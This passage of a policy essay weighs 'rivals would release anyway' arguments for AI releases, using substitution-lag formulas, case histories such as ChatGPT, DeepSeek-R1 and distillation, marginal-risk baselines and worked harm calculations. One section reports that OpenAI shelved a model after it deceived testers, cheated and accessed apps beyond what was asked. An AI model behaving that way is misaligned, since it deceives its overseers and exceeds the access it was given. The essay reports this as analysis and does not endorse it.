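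If the rates were reversed, withholding would mainly delay the defenders. Commey thinks this can happen when the attackers are a foreign intelligence agency or a well-funded criminal group, which can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, while the defenders are small organisations that obey the rules. Even then, release can help the attackers more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. In another of his examples, attackers have a rate of 2 and defenders 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack, and release adds 0.677 to the attackers and 0.607 to the defenders.

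Casual attackers have almost no way of finding a substitute, so *λ* is close to zero and release gives them nearly the full benefit. A developer that argues, as EleutherAI did, that determined attackers would get the capability anyway has not addressed the risk from casual attackers.

An incident in July showed how restrictions can delay defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders. Safeguards on commercial hosted models blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. It still recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a carefully checked open model ready for emergencies.

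Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview, giving selected defenders a head start, is an attempt to delay attackers without delaying everyone. Commey works out how likely such a head start is to succeed. Let *μ* be the rate at which the chosen defenders put protection in place, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the number of years before public release. The probability that a defender finishes before attackers have the capability by either route is

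*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − exp(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders beat the attackers if the race has no time limit, and the second part reduces that chance because the window closes. Suppose that defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5), attackers need three months (*λ* = 4) and the window lasts one year. The defenders then have an 11 percent chance of success. Keeping the window open for ever would barely improve it, because the attackers will almost certainly have found a substitute within the year. If the defenders worked five times as fast, their chance would rise to 38 percent. So when attackers are quick, spending money on repairing software helps more than a longer delay, which supports Anthropic's decision to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them.

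The model simplifies a good deal by treating each actor's search as independent. In practice, when Moonshot publishes weights, attackers and defenders everywhere get a substitute on the same day. The model also isn't enough to choose a policy. Commey compared four options, from permanent hosted access to open weights with few restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each option came out best in some of them. Hosted access was best in 7.7 percent of cases when he kept the assumptions within narrow ranges and in 32.3 percent when he widened the ranges, so the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

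### From a benchmark lag to an attacker's wait

AISI's figure of four to seven months comes from comparing the release dates of models with similar scores. In these formulas, *λ* describes how soon a particular attacker can use an adequate substitute, so AISI's figure doesn't directly give the time attackers have to wait.

Some attackers don't have to wait as long. Instead of using an open model, they may steal a model, trick a hosted one into helping or buy illegally resold access. They may also need only a model much weaker than the best, especially if their targets are poorly defended.

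Others wait longer because they can download a model before they can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. An attacker must also choose a target, get into its network and avoid discovery. "The Last Ones" leaves out most of this, since it gives the model access to the network from the start, has no active defenders and doesn't penalise setting off alarms.

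Release dates also don't always show how long a developer has had a capability. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, its best released model, and planned to keep the stronger model for internal use (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Open models may be further behind this unreleased model than any public comparison shows.

Two attackers can therefore face very different delays from the same benchmark lag. Suppose adequate open models arrive after six months on average, a rate of 2 a year. A criminal group can also try to buy resold access or steal a model, and each route succeeds at a rate of 1 a year. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes add up, so the group's total rate is 4 a year and its average wait is three months. A lone fraudster can only wait for the open model, and then needs another six months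 to find the hardware and learn to use it. Withholding Alder's hospital model would delay the group by three months on average and the fraudster by a year.

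## How much AI releases changed rivals' speed

When AISI measured how long open models took to match closed ones, it treated the open developers' speed as given. But those developers may have moved so fast partly because they were learning from the closed models. So when a company cites a short substitution lag to defend a release, earlier releases, including its own, may have helped shorten that lag.

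### Four channels

A release can speed up rivals in four ways. It can prove that something works, which makes a rival more willing to spend $50 million on the same approach. It can give rivals methods or weights. It can let rivals train their own models on the released model's answers, which researchers call distillation. And if customers like the product, it can bring money into the whole industry and make rival managers impatient.

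| Channel | What a rival gains | How a developer can limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that something works | Confidence to spend on the same approach | Keep the result secret |
| Published methods or weights | A recipe, or a finished model to build on | Publish neither |
| Distillation | Training examples from a better model | Restrict access and hide the model's reasoning |
| Money and urgency | Funding, and pressure to release sooner | Do little, once the product is popular |

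A developer that offers hosted access without publishing technical details withholds its methods and weights, but its release can still affect rivals' speed through the other three channels. If the developer publishes the weights, the release can affect rivals through all four.

These channels can make a rival build a capability sooner, or only make it release one it has already built. If Alder's launch leads Birch to publish a model it had already built, hospitals face that model earlier, even though Birch's researchers have not worked any faster.

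### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Earlier that year it had published the main training method, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to improve the model, and it kept ChatGPT's weights private. Rivals therefore learned little from the release about how to build a chatbot, but they did learn how much the public wanted one.

Google reacted within weeks. The New York Times reported in December that its managers had declared a "code red", and in January that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI products. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. In April it decided to merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January and added a chatbot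 to its search engine, Bing, on 7 February. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance".

Much of this was already under way before ChatGPT. Google had presented LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, in May 2021, and was letting small groups of users try it by the autumn of 2022. Microsoft had first invested in OpenAI in 2019. The new Bing ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT therefore sped up the decision to release these models to the public, not their creation. It also seems to have lowered Google's standard for releasing a product. Google's first advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value the day the press reported it.

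ChatGPT probably had a larger effect on capabilities later, by drawing money into AI. In May 2023, just under six months after the launch, the chipmaker Nvidia forecast quarterly revenue of about $11 billion, over 50 percent more than analysts had expected, because so many companies were buying chips for AI. Anthropic raised $450 million that same week. Sales then became a source of funds too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that more revenue means more money for computing power. He calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he covered.

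Nobody can say how much of that spending ChatGPT caused. Companies had been spending more on larger models for years. If OpenAI had waited, another popular chatbot might have set off the same rush a few months later.

### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, explained why it didn't in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation held in early 2025. He said Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was, or whether it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race". He thought the delay had "real commercial consequences", since Anthropic arguably gave up the chance to have ChatGPT's success, but he gave no figure. In return, he said, the delay set the company's culture.

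Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023. If it could have done so exactly six months earlier, in mid-September 2022, Claude would have come out about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. The delay therefore postponed the public race by eleven weeks at most. For the other fifteen weeks the race had already begun, so the delay held back only Anthropic.

Even eleven weeks may be an overestimate. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told their staff to launch one within weeks. If so, OpenAI was already hurrying because of Claude before Anthropic released it. Keeping a model private doesn't remove the urgency for competitors who know about it and expect it to come out soon, and Anthropic had made no public promise that OpenAI could rely on.

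This is one of the few cases in which "someone else would have done it" proved true within months. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile, the lost time also looks less valuable, because the models of 2022 were weaker still. But Anthropic also had reasons to delay besides avoiding starting a race. If it needed those months to test whether its own product was safe, OpenAI's launch was no reason to skip the tests.

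### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 gave rivals more technical information than ChatGPT had. It was a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, it disclosed that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning. It also published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more computation spent on each answer, so rivals could see that the approach worked. But OpenAI did not release the full method or the weights, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

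DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after the o1 preview and released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after the o1 preview. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, and that the finished version of o1 scored 79.2 percent.

DeepSeek might have built R1 without o1. It had published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and would probably have gone on improving it. Other companies were close too. Alibaba and Google previewed reasoning models in November and December, and Moonshot announced one on the same day as R1. The timing resembles one of Merton's multiple discoveries, but all these companies had seen o1. Their position was closer to that of Hancock, who started from Goodyear's rubber, than to that of Bell and Gray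 with the telephone. They could tell from OpenAI's graphs which of many possible methods was worth their computing power, but how many months this saved them is unknown.

DeepSeek released far more with R1. It published the weights under a licence that let anyone modify the model and train other models on its answers. In its paper, DeepSeek explained that it had rewarded a base model for correct final answers in the right format, without first showing it worked examples, and that the model's AIME score had risen from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. It also listed approaches that had failed, which saved other researchers from trying them. Within days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for less than $30 of computing. Hugging Face began an open project to rebuild the data and code that DeepSeek had not released.

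R1 clearly sped up researchers with small budgets. Its effect on the leading companies is harder to see, because they already had reasoning models or soon would. Sam Altman wrote a week after the release that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to its new competitor. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced in December that it planned to do so around the end of January.

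Amodei played down the episode, telling the CFR audience that DeepSeek's model was "literally just another data point on the cost reduction curve", because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold every year. On that trend, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $25 million in a year and about $6 million in two, so followers will be able to afford it whether or not anyone helps them. He did find it new and worrying that a Chinese company could now match the engineering of the leading American laboratories.

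His argument supports the excuse less than it seems to. Costs fall partly because developers publish methods and copy one another, so past releases helped cause the decline. If everyone had kept their methods secret since 2020, costs would still have fallen, but probably more slowly.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers had an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples and trained a small Meta model on them, for less than $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, answered much like OpenAI's. But "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", published later that year by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, found that imitations of this kind had picked up ChatGPT's style far better than its abilities. They impressed human raters even though their scores on most tests of knowledge and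 problem-solving hardly changed.

The technique works much better with reasoning models, because their answers show how they reached a solution. DeepSeek's R1 paper compares two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps and the other on about 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The first scored 47.0 percent on the AIME, a math contest, and the second scored 72.6 percent. Both copies started out the same, so the gap comes from the training, though the contest has only 30 questions. DeepSeek could also use all of R1's written reasoning, while a company that distils a rival's hosted model may see only a summary.

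Developers have also reported distillation of their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, this is direct evidence that a rival responded to a release.

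It doesn't show how much better MiniMax's models became. Sixteen million exchanges could be a large part of a training set or a small addition to it, and some may have been used for testing instead. DeepSeek's share was about 1 percent of the total, so distillation from Claude probably doesn't explain most of its progress. In material published with the R1 paper in Nature in 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained text written by OpenAI's models. To measure the effect properly, a company would have to train the same model with and without the rival's answers, as DeepSeek did with Alibaba's model, and publish the comparison, which the accused companies have little reason to do.

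Distillation mostly helps companies that are behind. It can bring a model close to the one it learns from but is a poor way to overtake it, so it explains short substitution lags better than it explains advances at the frontier. Leaders can also make distillation harder by refusing some customers. Constantin reported that Amodei listed turning away firms under Chinese control among the choices he was defending in October 2026. Such a ban loses the leader revenue and stops honest customers first, and a determined company can get round it, as the 24,000 accounts show.

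### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that researchers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on work without human help.

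If releases speed rivals up, withholding one should slow them down, or at least not speed them up. OpenAI's competitors showed no obvious sign of slowing. Anthropic published its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 at about the time of the announcement, and released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 six weeks later, on 9 November. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

However, six weeks is too short for a test. Anthropic must have started work on its November models before it knew what OpenAI would do, so those models would have come out at about the same time either way. A change of plan in September would affect models due in 2027. Anthropic did put off its next round of pretraining until at least January, but it gave safety as its reason, and it was already arguing for a slower pace before OpenAI cancelled anything.

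After the cancellation, rivals could still study and distil OpenAI's other recent models. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the news broke. Rivals also learned from the press that OpenAI had built a better model and how it was better. But they couldn't use that model, GPT-6.1 Astra, or train on its answers, and OpenAI lost the sales that would have helped pay for the model's successor.

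### What the capability trends show

If major releases had greatly sped up the industry, the effect might appear in measures of overall progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years covered as over the two years before. The best-fitting date for the change was April 2024, when the rate rose by 90 percent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models.

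METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Time horizons used to double every seven months, or grow about threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power.

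A change that began in April 2024 is hard to credit to a particular release. That was five months before o1's release, so o1's release can't have caused it, although Epoch AI says only that the two "roughly" coincide, and the true date is uncertain. April 2024 was also about 16 months after ChatGPT's release, which is roughly how long it might take to raise money, buy chips, build data centres and train models. The date therefore fits the theory that ChatGPT's success sped everyone up, but it fits equally well with the theory that several laboratories were independently learning to use reinforcement learning.

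Progress seems to have sped up again since. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to confidential data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

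| Measure | Period of faster progress | Rate compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | From April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizons, as Epoch AI analysed them | From October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's models on its own index | From October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| All developers' models on the same index | From October 2025 | 1.4 times |

These figures compare the industry, or one company, with its own past, so they don't isolate the effect of a rival's release. Many other things could have contributed to the difference, and in 2026 the most important is AI itself. Amodei wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

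Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If the company also gives them four times as much computing power, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase both together, and that AI's share then falls below half. Even though METR had months of inside access, there is still no agreement about what sped up a single company. It is much harder to work out from public data how much one company's release sped up another.

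The result can also depend on what one measures. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Judged by loss, Anthropic made almost no progress between them. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A step from 130 to 140 may be a larger or smaller improvement than a step from 150 to 160, so a line that bends upwards on one scale could be straight on another.

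### Why comparing before and after isn't enough

Suppose Alder releases a model in January. Its rival Birch's best score rose by 10 points in the year before and rises by 16 in the year after. In that second year, chips also become cheaper and Birch's engineers begin using AI to write their code, so the release may not explain all six extra points, though Alder's critics might say it does.

A third company, Cedar, can help separate these causes. It has the same chips and tools as Birch but operates in a country where Alder offers no service.

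| | Birch, which could use Alder's model | Cedar, which could not |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the year before | 10 points | 10 points |
| Progress in the year after | 16 points | 14 points |
| Increase | 6 points | 4 points |

Cedar sped up by four points without access to the model, so access explains at most two of Birch's six. At 14 points a year, two points equal a little under two months of progress. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if Birch and Cedar would otherwise have sped up equally. It also misses any effect of the release that reached both companies. If Cedar's managers read about Alder's success and Cedar's investors doubled its funding as a result, the release sped Cedar up too, and its true effect on Birch is more than two points.

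Release timing is also hard to interpret because companies often release a model when they think a rival is about to. OpenAI apparently launched ChatGPT for that reason. If Alder brings its release forward because Birch is close, Birch's model will appear soon afterwards even if Birch learned nothing from Alder. Public release dates also don't show when a model was built. Google's release of Bard looked like rapid progress, although its language model was almost two years old. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the opposite error, in which public releases hide acceleration. Looking only at Anthropic's public models, one could argue that the pace had changed only once, with a jump at Mythos Preview. Including unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

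Company records would be better evidence than benchmarks. If Birch's records showed that it planned to finish a reasoning model in June but moved the date to March in the week after Alder's launch, that would show the effect directly, and the minutes might give the reason. Records of how Birch divided its computing power between projects would show whether it acted on the new plan. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Evaluators embedded at several companies could compare such records before and after each release, and publish the size of the effect without the details.

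Researchers could also compare companies whose access to a model differs for reasons unrelated to their own progress. When Anthropic refuses to serve firms under Chinese control, or gives a model to selected partners months before everyone else, it creates groups similar to Birch and Cedar. Researchers would still have to find out which of the excluded firms had obtained access anyway.

Until someone does this work, the evidence doesn't support an estimate in months, or even a range, for how much any of these releases sped up rivals. It does support the claims that ChatGPT made Google release a chatbot sooner and that R1 let small research groups do things they could not have done that January without it. But we can't infer from either how much sooner the most capable models arrived.

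### How developers behave

Developers know more than outsiders about how much their releases speed up rivals, and they often act as if the effect were real. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI had acted on a similar belief when it hid o1's reasoning.

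A company has commercial reasons to keep such things secret, and protecting the world from faster competitors sounds better than protecting profits. Both explanations assume that rivals would benefit from the information. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss curves in late 2026, which Kaplan says laboratories rarely do. Only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, and a competitor can't learn from a slope how to achieve it.

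Anthropic could say, without contradicting itself, that sharing its research methods would speed up rivals but selling access to a finished model mostly doesn't, because customers see the model's answers and not the methods. That defence is weaker if rivals collect millions of the model's answers. A developer that publishes its weights along with a paper explaining how it trained them can't use it.

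## Calculating the difference a release makes

To calculate how much harm a release would add, a developer must first choose a baseline. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that researchers disagreed about the dangers of open models partly because many had not compared the models with anything. They proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning only the danger the models add. A chatbot may give accurate facts about a deadly virus, for example, but anyone can find many of the same facts online.

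Governments soon took up the idea. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary American guidelines, applies only to the marginal risk of misuse. It recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and estimate how much it would add to the models and other tools those people already have. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers seems to let them compare their models' security with that of open models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for safety.

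European transport regulators also make such comparisons, requiring a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens this principle to marginal risk. An AI developer, however, may compare itself with its most careless rival. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

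### Risks that add up

Suppose a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack on hospitals. Five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 2 points. All five pass because the regulator compares each one with the risk just before its release, but together they add 10 points. If the regulator had compared every release with the risk before the first one, it would have rejected the third, which brought the total increase to 6 points.

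The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends that companies or regulators decide how much risk is tolerable before they measure added risk. Few companies have defined their risk tolerance in terms outsiders can verify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated developers on this, and all of them scored below 25 percent.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used. A developer that compares its model only with existing ones can hide how much the total risk has grown.

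The problem is worse with open weights, because once the baseline includes them, it can't fall again. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not justify an open release by comparing it with their previous one, because each release would make the next easier to defend.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests basing precautions on how an open model compares with the best closed models. An open model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified tests. This saves effort on harmless models. But if the closed models block attackers and an open model doesn't, the open model can give attackers capabilities they didn't have before, even if it lags well behind the frontier.

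### When two developers cite each other

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have finished equivalent models. Releasing either one alone would add 7 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and releasing both would add 8. Alder expects Birch to release, so it reports a marginal risk of 1 point. Birch reasons the same way. Both release, and the risk rises by 8 points, but the risks they reported add up to only 2.

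*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warned that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

One remedy is to report overall and marginal risk together. Alder would then have to publish both its overall risk of 8 and its marginal risk of 1, and readers could see that neither company's marginal figure included most of the danger. Anthropic's risk reports, which it has promised to publish every three to six months, give both kinds of assessment. However, GovAI doubts that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would provoke as strong a reaction as a pause. Even with both numbers published, the companies or a regulator would still have to act to stop each release from being used to justify the other.

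### A worked decision

Suppose Alder could offer hosted access to its hospital model today, while Birch is still building an equivalent with weaker safeguards. Alder wants to know whether offering access now or withholding it would lead to less harm over the next 24 months. It measures harm in units, where one unit might be a day on which an attack closes a hospital.

If Alder holds back for the whole period, Birch releases its model at the end of month 6. Birch's model then causes 15 units of harm a month for 18 months, or 270 in total.

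If Alder releases now, its model causes 10 units a month. Birch learns from the release and hurries, so its model arrives at the end of month 4 instead. From then on the two models together cause 11 units a month, because most of the attackers who would have used Birch's model stay with Alder's, which is harder to misuse. The total is (4 × 10) + (20 × 11) = 260 units.

| Months | Harm if Alder holds back | Harm if Alder releases now | Difference |
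|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 22 | +22 |
| 7 to 24 | 270 | 198 | −72 |
| Total | 270 | 260 | −10 |

Alder's release prevents 10 units of harm, so on these numbers its defence succeeds. The release reduces harm because Alder's model is safer than Birch's and keeps attackers away from Birch's. If the two models were equally dangerous and Alder's came out first, the release could only add harm.

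The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two models together cause 11 units of harm a month. Birch's model would cause 15 units a month on its own but adds only 1 when Alder's is already available, so displacement is 14/15, or 93 percent. If the combined total were 12, Alder's release would lead to 280 units of harm, 10 more than holding back.

There are good reasons to expect less displacement than this. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may do more harm by combining two models with different strengths than by using either alone. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, tend to increase with the number of users. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent.

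Developers can also contradict themselves about how easily attackers switch models. If Alder says its weak safeguards make no difference, it is assuming that attackers could easily switch to a rival's model. It can't also say that its safer model protects people from the rival's, because that assumes the same attackers won't switch, even though the rival's model would serve them better.

### Changing one number at a time

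Alder can test its conclusion by changing one assumption and leaving the rest alone.

| Change | Harm if Alder holds back | Harm if Alder releases now | Effect of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 270 | 260 | Prevents 10 |
| Birch is due at month 12, or month 10 if Alder releases | 180 | 254 | Adds 74 |
| Alder's release also speeds up the rest of the industry, causing 20 more units | 270 | 280 | Adds 10 |
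| Alder counts only the first 12 months | 90 | 128 | Adds 38 |

Birch's release date matters most. If Alder's release always brings that date forward by two months, releasing does less harm than holding back only if Birch would otherwise arrive before about month 6.7. So if Birch would otherwise have arrived just over three weeks later than Alder predicted, releasing does more harm than holding back.

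The 20 units for speeding up the industry are a guess, because the evidence on past releases doesn't support even a rough estimate of how many months they saved rivals. A developer that leaves this effect out is also guessing, because leaving it out treats the effect as zero.

The choice of period matters because the harm from releasing comes early and the benefit comes later. The total benefit of Alder's release does not match the total harm until the middle of month 22. If hospitals would have repaired their software by then, or if much better models would have replaced both Alder's and Birch's, most of the later benefit disappears.

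Alder should also consider dates other than the most likely one. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Birch is due to release at month 6 and a 20 percent chance that it is due at month 12. Alder's release would prevent 10 units of harm in the first case and add 74 in the second, so on average it would add 6.8. Alder would need to be more than 88 percent sure of the earlier date for releasing to reduce expected harm. If the alternative to month 6 is that Birch never releases, Alder's release would add 240 units in that case, and Alder would need to be more than 96 percent sure.

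### Benefits and other options

So far Alder has counted only harm. Suppose that the models also help hospitals repair flaws, a benefit worth 6 units a month whether one or both are available. Over 24 months this comes to 144 units, but Birch's model would have provided 108 of them anyway, so Alder's release adds only 36. A developer that says rivals would have caused the same harm has to accept that they would also have provided many of the same benefits.

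With these benefits included, releasing now beats holding back by 46 units instead of 10. If Birch is due at month 12, the extra benefit is 72 units and the extra harm is 74, so the two choices are almost equal.

Alder also has options that fall between releasing now and holding back for two years. It could have its model ready and release it the same day as Birch. Some attackers would then choose Birch's model from the start, so suppose the two models together cause 13 units of harm a month instead of 11. Or Alder could first give selected hospitals access for six months. Suppose leaks cause 1 unit of harm a month during that time, the hospitals get half the usual benefit, and their repairs reduce the later harm from 13 units a month to 11.

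| Option, with Birch due at month 6 | Harm | Benefit | Harm minus benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Hold back for 24 months | 270 | 108 | 162 |
| Release when Birch does | 234 | 108 | 126 |
| Selected hospitals first, then release when Birch does | 204 | 126 | 78 |

By this calculation, giving selected hospitals early access is the best option. If Alder counts only harm, even releasing on the same day as Birch is better than releasing now. Birch's plans may therefore be a reason for Alder to have a model ready, but they don't show that Alder should release first. If each company released only when the other did, neither would release, and hospitals would avoid this harm.

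This option could lose Alder business, because customers may stay with whichever company reaches them first. Alder may also struggle to stay ready without alarming Birch, as OpenAI's reported reaction to Anthropic's unreleased chatbot suggests.

### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models early access for defenders as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the others respond. An AI laboratory decides how many weeks to reserve a new model for defenders before releasing it to everyone. A defender and an attacker then compete over the same software flaws.

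The idea comes from how security researchers already handle software flaws. Someone who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately and allows about 90 days for a repair before publishing the flaw. This works if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw in that time. AI makes them more likely to find it, so Landolt and colleagues propose giving defenders early access to the AI model instead.

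The defender has to find a flaw, write a repair, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write code to exploit it, or work backwards from a repair the defender has shipped. Each side can attempt one step a week, and better AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

Someone using Claude Mythos Preview has an estimated 31 percent chance of finding a flaw in a given week, 26 percent of writing an exploit, 31 percent of writing a repair and 37 percent of testing it. A step with a 31 percent chance takes about 3.2 weeks on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks to produce a working exploit, and the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a repair. If the attacker has only the older Claude Opus 4.6, an exploit takes about 12 weeks, so the defender will usually ship first.

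Giving both sides better AI therefore barely helps the defender. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses hardly change. Having a better model than the attacker does help the defender.

For Mythos Preview and two flaws, the laboratory's best choice was to reserve the model for defenders for 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and improved the defender's position by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that no user has repaired. With one flaw, the best delay was about 12 weeks. Some period of early access was best in 95 percent of 150 random variations of the estimates for one flaw.

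Mozilla reportedly used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This supports the idea that defenders can use a head start, but the 168-day figure has much weaker support.

Nobody had measured the weekly chances of success, so Landolt and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to estimate them from test results while playing five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. Because one model played all five, the estimates may well share the same mistakes. The cost to a laboratory of delaying a release is also unknown, so the researchers tried a range of costs and chose one at which the laboratory faced a real trade-off. A higher cost would make the best delay shorter.

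More importantly for a developer worried about rivals, the game has none. The attacker has to use the older model until the laboratory releases the new one. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to an early version of Mythos Preview on some hacking tests within weeks. If Birch publishes an equivalent model in week 4, the defenders' head start ends then, however long Alder planned to wait. Commey's formula allows for this by including the rate at which attackers find substitutes. A fuller model would also let Birch respond to Alder's choice. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work.

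### Dividing the responsibility

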